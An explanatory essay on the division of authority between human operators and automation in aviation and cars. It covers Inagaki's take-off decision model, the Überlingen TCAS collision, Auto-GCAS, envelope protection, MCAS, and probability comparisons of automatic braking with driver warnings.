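The two ends of the result are not equally secure. In the example, pilots beat the computer well below V1 when they dismiss 10 per cent of true alerts. If they dismiss 15 per cent, their expected loss rises from 0.26 to 0.33 and the computer's 0.30 is better. The balance tips at about 13 per cent. In general, pilots do better only if the unneeded stops they prevent are worth more than the take-offs with a failed engine that they cause:

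(share of alerts that are true) × (share of true alerts dismissed) × (cost of taking off with a failed engine) < (share of alerts that are false) × (share of false alerts recognised) × (cost of an unneeded stop)

The ordering of the two policies far below V1 also depends on what share of alerts are true and how likely pilots are to hesitate over true and false ones. With the costs in the example, if pilots are equally likely to hesitate over both, the distrustful policy is better only if no more than a third of alerts are true. For it to be better when 70 per cent are true, pilots would have to be nearly five times as likely to hesitate over a false alert as over a true one.

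Inagaki's 2003 and 2005 accounts of the proof list its main assumptions, but they set no limits on these error rates or harms. In the simplified version, the ordering far below V1 cannot hold without such limits. It would help to assume that a pilot who wrongly dismisses a true alert at low speed can notice the loss of thrust and still stop before V1. The mistake would then do much less harm than a take-off with a failed engine. Without an assumption like this, the claim that the pilot should decide far below V1 depends on how good the pilot's judgement is.

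The case for letting the computer decide when neither it nor the pilot could stop in time rests on far fewer assumptions. It does not depend on how often alerts are true or how well the computer recognises false ones. Continuing is better whenever an overrun is worse than a take-off with a failed engine, and the overrun need not be 50 times as bad, as it is in the example. Of the analysis's results, the one that conflicts with the human-centred rule therefore holds for the widest range of numbers. Inagaki drew on this and related results when he wrote that the human-centred principle is "not always right" from the viewpoint of safety.

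This conclusion still assumes that the aircraft can fly. If birds had damaged several engines, or the controls had jammed, overrunning the runway might be less dangerous than trying to take off. A pilot might feel that the aircraft was not responding, while a computer that monitored only the aircraft's speed and the state of one engine would continue the take-off. Human-centred designers worry about this kind of unforeseen situation. Adding it to the model would require estimates of how often the aircraft cannot fly, how often pilots would recognise this, and how often they would wrongly think that the aircraft could not fly.

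The computer must also have the correct V1. If the crew entered too low a weight, the calculated V1 could be wrong, and the computer might take or hand over authority at the wrong speed. Inagaki's listed assumptions include false alerts from the engine sensor, but not a separate failure of the computer that decides. A designer would have to weigh the risk of such a failure against the risk that pilots stop late.

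### Telling the pilot what to do

Defenders of human authority can reply that the pilot's mistake comes from a poor display. Pilots who see an "Engine failure" message know what has happened but still have to work out whether to stop, as they should before V1, or continue, as they should after it. Inagaki notes that pilots sometimes make errors at this step. His proposed display shows "Go" or "Abort" instead, so pilots no longer have to compare the time of the failure with the aircraft's present speed.

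Inagaki showed that this display makes all three expected losses equal when it is too late for anyone to stop by V1. The computer then has no advantage over a pilot with either policy, and designers can leave final authority with the pilot. But the losses are equal only if pilots follow the message. In the example, if they stopped after 1 per cent of "Go" messages, their expected loss would be 0.99 × 1.40 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.39, compared with the computer's 1.40.

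The display therefore preserves the pilot's authority but transfers most of the judgement to the computer, leaving the pilot only the ability to refuse. In the model, the aircraft can always fly and the "Go" message is always right at this point, so refusing it can only make the outcome worse, although in a real take-off refusing could save an aircraft that could not fly.

A better message also cannot speed up the pilot's physical response. Just before V1, there is still an interval when a computer could begin stopping the aircraft but a pilot could not, and which of them should decide still depends on the situation. An "Abort" message may be correct when it appears but out of date by the time the pilot reaches for the throttles. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, studied such "time-fragile" characteristics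 experimentally and found "Go" and "Abort" messages more effective than a conventional engine-failure caution.

Another way to help pilots is to support their judgement earlier in the take-off run. *The effect of an advisory system on pilots' go/no-go decision during take-off* describes ATOMS, a prototype designed to improve pilots' judgement of how the aircraft is accelerating and how well it could slow down. Its developers tested it in a full-flight simulator and considered it promising for take-off safety. Such a system can help pilots prepare for the decision before they have to make it, unlike a message that appears only after a failure. But it leaves the final action to them, so it cannot remove the delay between deciding to stop and starting to stop.

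### The simulator test

In 1999, Inagaki, Yasuhiko Takae and Neville Moray tested whether better displays would be enough. They built a simulator of a two-engine aircraft and varied the display, the phase of the take-off run in which the alert came, and the division of authority between human and computer. In manual mode, the human had full authority over the decision and the controls. In adaptive mode, the computer could change its level of automation as the situation changed. It could also take over to continue the take-off if it determined that the human could not begin stopping the aircraft before V1.

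Inagaki reports that the "Go" and "Abort" messages helped participants make correct decisions. Some overruns still occurred in manual mode, but none occurred in the adaptive mode. Inagaki adds that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between human and computer.

These results support the model's prediction about late stops, but the strength of that support is hard to judge. Inagaki's accounts do not give the number of participants or overruns, so readers cannot tell whether manual mode produced a few accidents or many. They also do not separate the overruns by display, so it is unclear how many, if any, happened after a participant had seen an explicit "Go".

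The absence of overruns in the adaptive mode is not very surprising, because the computer was designed to prevent the late stops that cause them. If it correctly judges that the human can no longer begin stopping by V1 and then continues the take-off, the human cannot stop late. This arrangement worked in the simulator, but a fuller comparison would also count the harm from wrong takeovers, including cases in which the computer used an incorrect V1 or continued with an aircraft that could not fly.

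The adaptive mode let the computer take over only to continue a take-off, which is easier for pilots to accept than a computer that stops the aircraft while they are trying to fly it. Inagaki has also suggested that operators could approve automatic life-saving actions in advance. For example, a crew might authorise the computer before the take-off run to continue if an engine failed too late for them to stop. They would then have made the general decision themselves, with time to consider it, but could not veto the computer in the second or two when it acted.

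## Aircraft systems that act without or against the pilot

Inagaki's take-off computer was an experimental design, but aircraft already in service carry other systems that advise pilots in an emergency, act for them, or limit what they can do. The table compares these systems by who acts, how much time there is, and whether the pilot can override them.

| System | What the machine does | When it does so | Can the pilot override it? |
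|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS, for avoiding other aircraft | Tells the pilot to climb or descend | 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach | Yes, by not following the advice |
| Enhanced ground-proximity warning | Tells the pilot to pull up | 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact | Yes, by not following the warning |
| Auto-GCAS, for keeping fighters from hitting the ground | Flies the aircraft away from the ground | At the last instant | Yes |
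| Airbus envelope protection | Limits what the pilot's controls can command | Throughout normal flight | Not with the controls |
| Boeing envelope protection | Makes the controls harder to move | When the aircraft nears a limit | Yes, with more force |
| MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, as first built | Pushed the nose down | When one sensor showed the nose too high | Yes, but with difficulty |
| Emergency automatic landing | Chooses an airport and lands | With minutes to spare | Yes |

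### Advice on avoiding other aircraft

TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates from their replies whether one is on a collision course. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of a 2002 collision, explains how the system works above 20,000 feet. When another aircraft is 48 seconds from its closest approach, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, and the crew should look for the aircraft but not yet manoeuvre. At 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The crew should reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds, without waiting for a controller's permission.

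If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate the advisories so that one crew climbs while the other descends. TCAS can later issue an advisory to climb or descend faster, or reverse the original one, but it cannot move the controls. Inagaki notes that a pilot who is sure an advisory is wrong may disregard it, although the coordination makes this risky. A crew that does the opposite of its advisory may fly into the path of the other aircraft if that aircraft's crew is obeying its own.

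### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. The German BFU's official *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) found no technical defect in either aircraft and no evidence that TCAS had malfunctioned.

Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for them while his colleague rested. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards another airport, so he was working at two screens and on two radio frequencies. Maintenance had disabled the visual alert that would have shown him the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach Zurich because the telephone connection was not working.

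Both crews received a traffic advisory 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the Zurich controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. They were starting to descend when TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no assigned duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller, and the crew continued to descend.

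The controller then repeated his instruction and told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. They reported this by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller had turned back to the Airbus, believing he had solved the problem, and did not notice the message. The Tupolev's copilot again pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, but both aircraft were still descending when they collided.

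TCAS could reverse an advisory, but only under several conditions, including an altitude difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction and at least four seconds left before the predicted collision. Designers had added these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made TCAS less trustworthy. At Überlingen, both aircraft descended together and the conditions were never met, so TCAS did not reverse its advisories.

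The accident is a strong case against letting pilots choose between conflicting instructions. The Tupolev's commander had full authority and about 35 seconds to act after the resolution advisory, but he lacked the information to choose well. He did not know that the other crew had received the opposite advice, and the controller did not know that TCAS had advised either crew. The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but concluded that a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

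However, the commander's written guidance was inconsistent. The Tupolev's operations manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. Under international procedures, pilots were to use their best judgement and full authority. The FAA account reports that each crew was following the procedures in which it had been trained. The BFU thought that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The crew had attended TCAS courses but had not practised responding to its advisories in a simulator.

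### A rule for conflicting instructions

ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, had already circulated training objectives in 1997 that called for pilots to follow a TCAS resolution advisory if a controller's instruction conflicted with it. After Überlingen, the German investigators asked for the same rule in ICAO's binding standards and procedures. Under ICAO's later wording, pilots are to follow the advisory even against a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

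Pilots may still refuse to follow a TCAS advisory, but the rule limits their reasons for doing so. They may refuse if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence. Seeing another aircraft is not a sufficient reason, because it may not be the one that triggered the advisory. Controllers have also lost some authority. Once a pilot reports a manoeuvre that TCAS has advised, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the controller's earlier instruction.

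Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) assessed compliance with the rule for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, using radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. They concluded that pilots often flew advisories incorrectly. Airbus cites a EUROCONTROL study in which crews correctly followed only 33.7 per cent of advisories to climb or descend. The aircraft did not reach the expected target in another 44.2 per cent of cases, and the crew did not fly the advisory correctly in the remaining 22.1 per cent.

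*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international controllers' federation IFATCA, reports a different set of EUROCONTROL results, in which pilots responded correctly in 38 per cent of cases and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34 per cent. Radar shows how an aircraft moved but not why, so these figures cannot separate deliberate refusals from slow or clumsy flying. They do show that giving pilots clear advice and a clear rule does not ensure that they follow the advice.

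One remedy is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a document from the European air traffic research programme, proposed this because pilots' imperfect responses reduce the safety benefit of TCAS. The autopilot of the Airbus A380, an early example, can follow the advisory and then return to the selected altitude, according to IFALPA's *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, a position paper from the international pilots' federation. The pilot can still choose to fly the manoeuvre by hand.

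If the pilot does nothing, an aircraft with ordinary TCAS stays on its dangerous course, whereas one with TCAS coupled to an engaged autopilot avoids the collision. But this coupling might not have prevented the Überlingen collision. The Tupolev's crew had switched off the autopilot's control of pitch to follow the controller's instruction, and a commander who trusted the controller could have overridden an automatic climb.

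### Avoiding the ground

Ground-proximity warning systems also leave the action to the pilot. The enhanced version compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. Inagaki reports that it gives a caution 40 to 60 seconds before a possible collision with the ground, then a warning to pull up.

A pilot can obey such a warning and still crash. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, accepted a more direct route to save time. They were too high for the new approach, so they extended the speed brakes, which are panels on the wings that increase drag. They then entered a wrong command in the flight computer, and the aircraft flew into a mountainous area. When the ground-proximity warning sounded, the pilot pulled up and applied maximum thrust but did not retract the speed brakes, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

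Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the speed brakes automatically could have prevented the accident. Pilots have almost no reason to use speed brakes and maximum thrust together, so the mechanism, without being ordered to, would have helped the pilot do what he was already attempting. This is easier to reconcile with human command than a machine that rejects the pilot's chosen course, but it requires the designers to be right that the combination is always a mistake.

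The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) in fighter aircraft uses satellite navigation, a terrain database and a model of the aircraft's performance to predict a crash. If the pilot does not respond in time, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path, as Military & Aerospace Electronics describes. The pilot can override the manoeuvre but does not have to trigger it, according to Defense One's sponsored article *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020).

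Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that intervened too early would interfere with their work and encourage them to switch it off. The designers therefore ranked three requirements: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then avoid collisions. To reduce unwanted activations, the system waits until almost no time is left to recover. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* describes a recovery that starts "at the last instant". The delay gives pilots every chance to act first but leaves little margin for errors in the terrain data or predicted path.

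The case for automatic action is clearest when the pilot is unconscious and cannot respond to a warning or a request for permission. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, reports on a trainee who lost consciousness under high g-forces in an F-16. Auto GCAS took over and rolled the aircraft upright, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto-GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. The laboratory attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying controllable aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 fatalities. However, the laboratory helped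 to develop the system, and a count of saves does not show how often it intervened unnecessarily.

Inagaki describes Auto-GCAS as moving from level 4 to level 6 on the scale of automation when the pilot does not respond to the warning. So little time is left by then that the veto mainly lets the pilot stop a manoeuvre that has already begun. The pilot therefore has final authority in principle, but Auto-GCAS can act before the pilot exercises it.

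### Limits on the pilot's controls

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. On many modern airliners, computers interpret the movements of the pilot's controls and can keep the aircraft within this range. Airbus and Boeing do this in different ways.

Airbus introduced hard protection, a block that the pilot cannot override, on the A320 in 1988. In normal operation, the computers do not let the pilot bank beyond 67 degrees, exceed 2.5 times the force of gravity or raise the nose far enough to stall. Some equipment failures remove these limits, and the crew can remove them by switching off certain computers. Boeing used soft protection, which the pilot can override, on the 777, which entered service in 1995. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, for example, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by applying more force.

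Airbus's reason is that pilots in an emergency can use everything the aircraft can safely do without judging where the limit is. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back at once. Without such protection, the pilot might pull too hard and stall, or too gently and hit the mountain. Boeing's reason is that the pilot is responsible for the aircraft and may face an emergency in which exceeding a limit is less dangerous than staying within it. The extra force warns pilots that they are near the limit but still lets them exceed it.

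Both sides of the disagreement can cite the Boeing 747 that dived near San Francisco in 1985. During the recovery, the aircraft was subjected to about five times the force of gravity, twice the Airbus limit. It was damaged but landed safely. Supporters of soft protection can argue that a hard limit might have prevented the recovery, while supporters of hard protection can reply that a limit on bank angle might have kept the aircraft from rolling into the dive. In one of Billings's examples, the crew banked to 50 degrees to avoid a collision, which Airbus's bank-angle limit would have allowed.

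Hard protection can also act on false information. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, froze on a Lufthansa A321 soon after it left Bilbao. The computers wrongly calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and lowered its nose. It lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. They later switched off an air-data unit, which removed the protection and restored normal handling. Both designs therefore depend on the pilot in some failures, but the Airbus crew first had to work out which equipment to switch off.

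### The 737 MAX and Germanwings accidents

MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, caused a much worse failure of the same kind. It moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The original version used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. False readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

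The pilots could override MCAS by countering it with switches on the control wheel or by cutting off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first accident, and the false readings also set off several other warnings. The Ethiopian crew cut off the motor, but at high speed they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

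These accidents show that final authority does little for a crew that cannot identify the problem or physically correct it in time, but they do not show that software should never act without a pilot's order. Boeing's approved redesign kept MCAS but made it compare two sensors and act only once for each high-nose event. It also cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column.

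Germanwings flight 9525 shows a danger of giving the pilot the final say. On 24 March 2015, the captain of the A320 left the cockpit, and the copilot locked him out and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet as the aircraft flew towards the French Alps. The copilot did not respond to the ground-proximity warnings, and all 150 people aboard died. The A320's envelope protection did not prevent the crash because the aircraft was flying within its limits until it hit the mountain.

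The rule that the human has final authority assumes that the human is trying to land safely. The Germanwings copilot was determined to crash, and a machine could have prevented it only if it had been able to reject his commands and keep him from switching it off. An overridable system like Auto-GCAS might not have stopped him. But a machine that pilots cannot override would be dangerous on an aircraft with a faulty sensor, because the crew could not stop it from acting on false readings. The crash is therefore a reason to consider automatic ground avoidance in airliners, but it does not establish that the benefits would outweigh the risk of removing the pilot's override.

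The captain also had legitimate authority over the flight, but he could not use it because the reinforced door, designed to keep hijackers out, let the person inside block entry. A second pilot in the cockpit could have intervened without any change to the machine's authority.

### Emergency landing and smaller crews

Some small aircraft can now land themselves if the pilot becomes incapacitated. A passenger can activate Garmin's Autoland by pressing a button, or the system can activate itself if it detects that the pilot is not responding. It then chooses an airport, warns controllers by radio, lands and stops the aircraft. A pilot who recovers can take back control. Unlike Auto-GCAS, Autoland usually has minutes to act, so its designers can give the pilot a realistic chance to cancel.

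The system's first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, Colorado. According to the operator, the system activated automatically after the cabin lost pressure, and the two pilots, who had put on oxygen masks, chose to let it continue. On this account, the landing shows that the system can complete a real flight, but the pilots were not incapacitated and kept final authority.

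Automatic landing could also support proposals to fly airliners with fewer pilots. Under one proposal, one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other rested. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency studied this and concluded in 2025 that it could not sufficiently show the arrangement to be as safe as today's two-pilot operations. An automatic landing system can help if the only pilot at the controls becomes incapacitated, but it does not replace a second pilot who checks decisions and shares the work.

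In the Überlingen collision, the Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the resolution advisory came because the copilot had gone to the lavatory. He started the descent correctly, but the crew did not report it to the controller for 23 seconds. BFU attributed the delay partly to the captain having to do both pilots' work and partly to a busy radio frequency. But an extra crew member is a safeguard only if the others listen. In the Tupolev, one of the five people in the cockpit questioned the decision to descend, but the commander did not change it.

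### Why the rule depends on training and time

Inagaki argues that the right division of authority depends on the form of transport, because private drivers have less training than airline pilots and may have only a few seconds to respond after a warning, compared with 15 to 35 seconds after a TCAS advisory. He concludes that no single form of adaptive automation suits every kind of transport.

The aviation cases support his argument but also show that more training and time are not always enough. The Tupolev's commander had thousands of flying hours and more time than most drivers would have, yet he followed the wrong instruction. The trainee in the F-16 could not use his training because he was unconscious. Operators also need to be fit to act and to have the relevant information, and a machine should take over only if its information is reliable enough.

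Aviation dealt with conflicting instructions by writing a clear rule and training crews to follow it. This is much harder to do with private drivers, who rarely practise emergencies and have no second driver to check their decisions. A car may therefore need to brake automatically in a situation where an airliner would only advise its pilot.

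## Braking when the driver has not: warning compared with automatic action

When a car brakes hard and the driver behind it does not react, that driver's car can either warn him or brake by itself. Drivers sometimes ignore warnings and always need time to act on them, so the main reason to only warn is that the car's computer can be wrong. If it mistakes a harmless scene for a dangerous one and brakes, the vehicle behind may run into the car. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares the two kinds of support using a probability model in which the computer can be wrong about both the traffic and the driver.

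### The probability model

The computer first judges whether the traffic situation is unsafe. If it finds the situation unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking, and it gives support only if it finds that he is not. In the notation, plain letters stand for what is true and letters in quotation marks for what the computer judges to be true:

- U means that the situation is unsafe, for example because the car ahead is braking hard, and S means that it is safe.
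- A means that the driver is taking the necessary action, here braking, and NA means that he is not.
- "U", "S", "A" and "NA" are the computer's corresponding judgements.
- P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer judges the situation unsafe when it is unsafe. P("U"|S) is the probability that it judges a safe situation unsafe, and the other probabilities follow the same pattern.
- P(IA|warning) is the probability that the driver initiates the action, IA, after a warning.

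Suppose the situation is unsafe and the driver is not braking. The computer gives support only if it gets both judgements right. If errors in the two judgements are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities. The model assumes that automatic braking then always prevents the crash, so the probability of prevention is:

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

A warning prevents the crash only if the driver also responds to it, which adds a third factor:

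P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

The third factor cannot be greater than 1, so automatic braking prevents at least as many crashes as a warning. This is true however unreliable the computer is, because poor detection reduces both probabilities in the same proportion.

The computer can also give support that nobody needs. If the situation is unsafe but the driver is already braking, the support is redundant. This happens when the computer recognises the danger but misses the driver's braking:

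P("U"|U) × P("NA"|A)

If the driver is already braking, a warning may confuse or annoy him, while automatic braking may slow the car a little harder than he expected. Inagaki and Sheridan expect such unnecessary warnings and braking to be rare, because modern cars can detect whether the driver is pressing the brake pedal.

False support is a more serious problem. It occurs when the situation is safe and the driver has no reason to brake, but the computer believes that he has:

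P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)

The computer can correctly detect that the driver is not braking but wrongly judge that he should be, so checking the driver accurately does not prevent this error. The error is equally likely whether the system warns the driver or brakes automatically, but a false warning can make the driver distrust the system, while false braking can cause a rear-end collision.

### A worked example

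The equations do not show which kind of support is better overall, because they leave out how often dangerous situations arise and how much harm each error does. An example with invented numbers can include these factors. Suppose that the computer detects 98 per cent of unsafe situations and 99 per cent of cases in which the driver is not braking, and that it misjudges one safe situation in 1,000 as unsafe. Suppose also that drivers respond to 80 per cent of warnings and that, of one million occasions when the driver is not braking, 100 are unsafe and would end in a crash without support.

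Automatic braking prevents 100 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 97.0 of these crashes. Warnings prevent 80 per cent as many, or 77.6. On the other 999,900 occasions, each system activates falsely 999,900 × 0.001 × 0.99 = 990 times.

| Result per million occasions | Automatic braking | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 97 | 78 |
| Crashes not prevented | 3 | 22 |
| False activations | 990 | 990 |

Roughly ten out of eleven activations are false, because safe situations are so much more common than unsafe ones. Automatic braking prevents about 19.4 more crashes than warnings do, but it replaces 990 false warnings with 990 false brakings. It is better only if:

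990 × (cost of a false braking − cost of a false warning) < 19.4 × (cost of a crash)

Automatic braking is therefore better than a warning only if a false braking does less additional harm than about 1/51 of the harm of a crash, compared with a false warning. Suppose that false warnings do no harm and that false braking does harm only by causing crashes as bad as those that automatic braking prevents. Warnings would then be better if more than about one false braking in 51 caused such a crash.

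The limit depends heavily on the inputs. It would fall to about 1/510 of a crash if only 10 of the million occasions were unsafe, and to about 1/204 if drivers responded to 95 per cent of warnings. It would rise to about 1/5 if the computer misjudged only one safe situation in 10,000. The accuracy of the driver check makes no difference, because P("NA"|NA) multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. A designer who wants to justify automatic braking over a warning should therefore work on the detector that watches the road.

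### How far the assumptions hold

Both formulas use the same detection probabilities, as if the computer judged the traffic at the same moment whether it warns the driver or acts automatically. In practice, a warning has to come early enough for the driver to react. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a computer could make fewer false detections by waiting for more information, but that a later warning is harder for the driver to act on.

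Automatic braking can wait longer than a warning can. Suppose that waiting cut its false detections from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000 without reducing the number of crashes it prevented. It would then brake falsely about 198 times, compared with 990 false warnings from a warning system. Automatic braking would be better than warning as long as one false braking did less harm than about a tenth of a crash plus five false warnings. Assuming that both systems act at the same moment can therefore understate the case for automatic braking.

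The assumption that automatic braking always works has the opposite effect. If the computer waits too long or the road is wet, the car may brake and still crash. In the example, automatic braking would have no advantage over a warning if it avoided only 80 per cent of the crashes it tried to prevent, while every driver who responded to a warning avoided a crash. Inagaki and Sheridan's finding that action always prevents more accidents therefore holds only if automatic braking is about as likely to succeed as a driver who responds.

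Whether the computer's two judgements go wrong independently matters much less for crash prevention. With error rates of 2 and 1 per cent, the computer gets both right between 97 and 98 per cent of the time, however closely the errors are related.

Automatic braking and warnings would both lose more of their benefit if the computer tended to miss the same dangers as the driver. This may happen in fog or glare, which can hide the car ahead from both the driver and a camera. If the computer detected only 70 per cent of the dangers that the driver missed, automatic braking would prevent about 69 crashes and warnings about 55. A detection rate measured in good conditions would therefore exaggerate the benefit of both.

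The model also counts not braking in an unsafe situation as a mistake, although some drivers may have seen the danger and be about to steer around it. Sudden automatic braking could interfere with that manoeuvre. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that letting drivers take authority back from the machine might reduce the harm from unwanted braking. However, Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, considers it unrealistic to expect drivers to do this in an emergency, because they would have only a few seconds to notice the problem, decide to intervene and act. An override may shorten unnecessary braking, but the driver behind will already have had to react when it began.

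### Tests with drivers in a simulator

Experiments can test whether the model's probability that a driver responds to a warning is below 1. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) compared auditory warnings, automatic action and no support in a moving driving simulator, and found that both kinds of support helped to prevent accidents. *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) again found both effective, but warnings sometimes failed to keep drivers safe.

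Inagaki and Sheridan explain that these failures occurred when drivers disregarded the warnings, and that automatic action was more effective in those cases. Inagaki and colleagues saw the failures as showing a possible limit to the assumption that the human should always be in control.

Participants also accepted automatic braking well, but they were less willing to let the machine block a lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may more readily accept a machine that does what they have failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want. In the 2007 experiment, participants accepted action started by the machine as long as it could not surprise them.

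These experiments assumed that the computer never misjudged the traffic or the driver. They support the claim that some drivers do not respond to warnings, but they leave out false braking, the main disadvantage of automatic braking. No participant experienced anything like the 990 false brakings in the worked example, and drivers who had might have been less willing to accept the system.

### Simulated drivers who become complacent

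The probability model also assumes that drivers behave in the same way whichever system they have. Inagaki and Furukawa (2004), in *Computer Simulation for the Design of Authority in the Adaptive Cruise Control*, had already examined what might happen if they do not. Their simulated car follows another at 100 kilometres per hour, using adaptive cruise control that can brake at up to 0.2 g, or a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. At the end of each trip, the car ahead brakes at 0.4 g, which is too hard for the cruise control to match. The researchers compared three designs:

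- An alert tells the driver to brake hard, and the cruise control continues its ordinary braking (level 4 on the scale of automation).
- The same alert sounds, and the car brakes at 0.4 g if the driver has not responded within two seconds (level 6).
- The car sounds the alert and brakes at 0.4 g at the same time (level 6.5).

Each simulated driver starts out vigilant. After a run of smooth slowdowns he becomes one step more trusting, and eventually he enters an inactive state in which he ignores every alert. Getting alarmingly close to the car ahead makes him one step more alert, but nothing can bring him out of the inactive state. A vigilant driver brakes 1.5 seconds after an alert on average, and a driver with complete faith in the system takes 3 seconds. One in five of those with complete faith panics and does nothing useful.

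Inagaki and Furukawa ran each combination of conditions 5,000 times. The table shows the crashes on trips with 100 earlier slowdowns, 10 per cent of them alarming, for drivers who become more trusting after 10 smooth slowdowns in a row.

| Design | Crashes when following at 80 metres | Crashes when following at 50 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only | 1,300 | 1,478 |
| Alert, then braking after two seconds | 0 | 1,280 |
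| Alert and braking at once | 0 | 0 |

The two-second delay does no harm at 80 metres, but at 50 metres it makes automatic braking useless for preventing crashes among drivers who do not respond. Shortening the delay to one second might help those drivers, but Inagaki and Furukawa doubt that one second is long enough for a driver to hear an alert, understand it and act.

However, counting crashes makes the delayed design look worse than it is. At the speeds and braking rates in the simulation, a car with delayed braking and an unresponsive driver would need a gap of about 51 metres to stop in time. With a gap of 50 metres, it would hit the car ahead at about 11 kilometres per hour. With an alert only, the difference in speed at impact would be about 50 kilometres per hour. At that distance, delayed braking prevents few crashes but makes most of the remaining ones much less severe.

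Inagaki and Furukawa also considered that drivers might stay vigilant for longer if they know that only they can make an emergency stop. When they assumed that drivers with just the alert became more trusting only after 20 smooth slowdowns, crashes at 50 metres fell from 1,478 to 19. That is far fewer than the 1,280 crashes with delayed braking and drivers who became complacent sooner. If drivers with delayed braking were equally slow to become complacent, they had only 4 crashes.

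The difference between 19 and 1,280 crashes shows how much complacency could matter, but it is not evidence that automatic braking makes drivers complacent, because the researchers chose how quickly each group lost vigilance. Their assumptions were also severe. On trips of 100 slowdowns with no alarming moments, every driver who became more trusting after 10 smooth slowdowns ended up inactive. Even so, braking at once prevented every crash. The simulation did not include false detections, so it could not show how often this design would brake unnecessarily.

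### Overreliance on warnings

Inagaki distinguishes overtrust from overreliance, which people often treat as the same. Overtrust is the mistaken belief that a system is trustworthy, and overreliance is the decision to depend on it because of that belief. Both can occur with warnings as well as automatic brakes.

Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, tested this with 20 students in a driving simulator. The students used low-speed adaptive cruise control in heavy traffic and had to take over when the car ahead braked too hard for it. In most trials, a function-limit alert warned them when the cruise control could not brake hard enough. Each student completed 17 trials of about three minutes. The first three had no alert, and in the next seven the alerts worked correctly. In the eleventh, the car ahead braked hard but no alert sounded.

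The students took an average of 1.62 seconds to brake in the last trial before the alerts were introduced, and 1.29 seconds once they were used to them. When the alert failed, they took 2.63 seconds, about a second longer than before they had alerts at all. Comments recorded during the experiment suggest that they had come to rely on the alerts. Before the failure, 15 of 27 comments described using the alerts to judge the situation. Afterwards, only 6 of 28 did, while 20 described judging the situation themselves and using the alert as confirmation.

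For half of the students, the alert failed again in the next trial. They took 3.25 seconds to brake after the first failure and 1.73 seconds after the second. The improvement may not last, because the students' ratings of the alerts recovered quickly once the alerts worked again. Inagaki and colleagues concluded that designers cannot count on a failure to keep drivers vigilant, and that cars need a technical backup.

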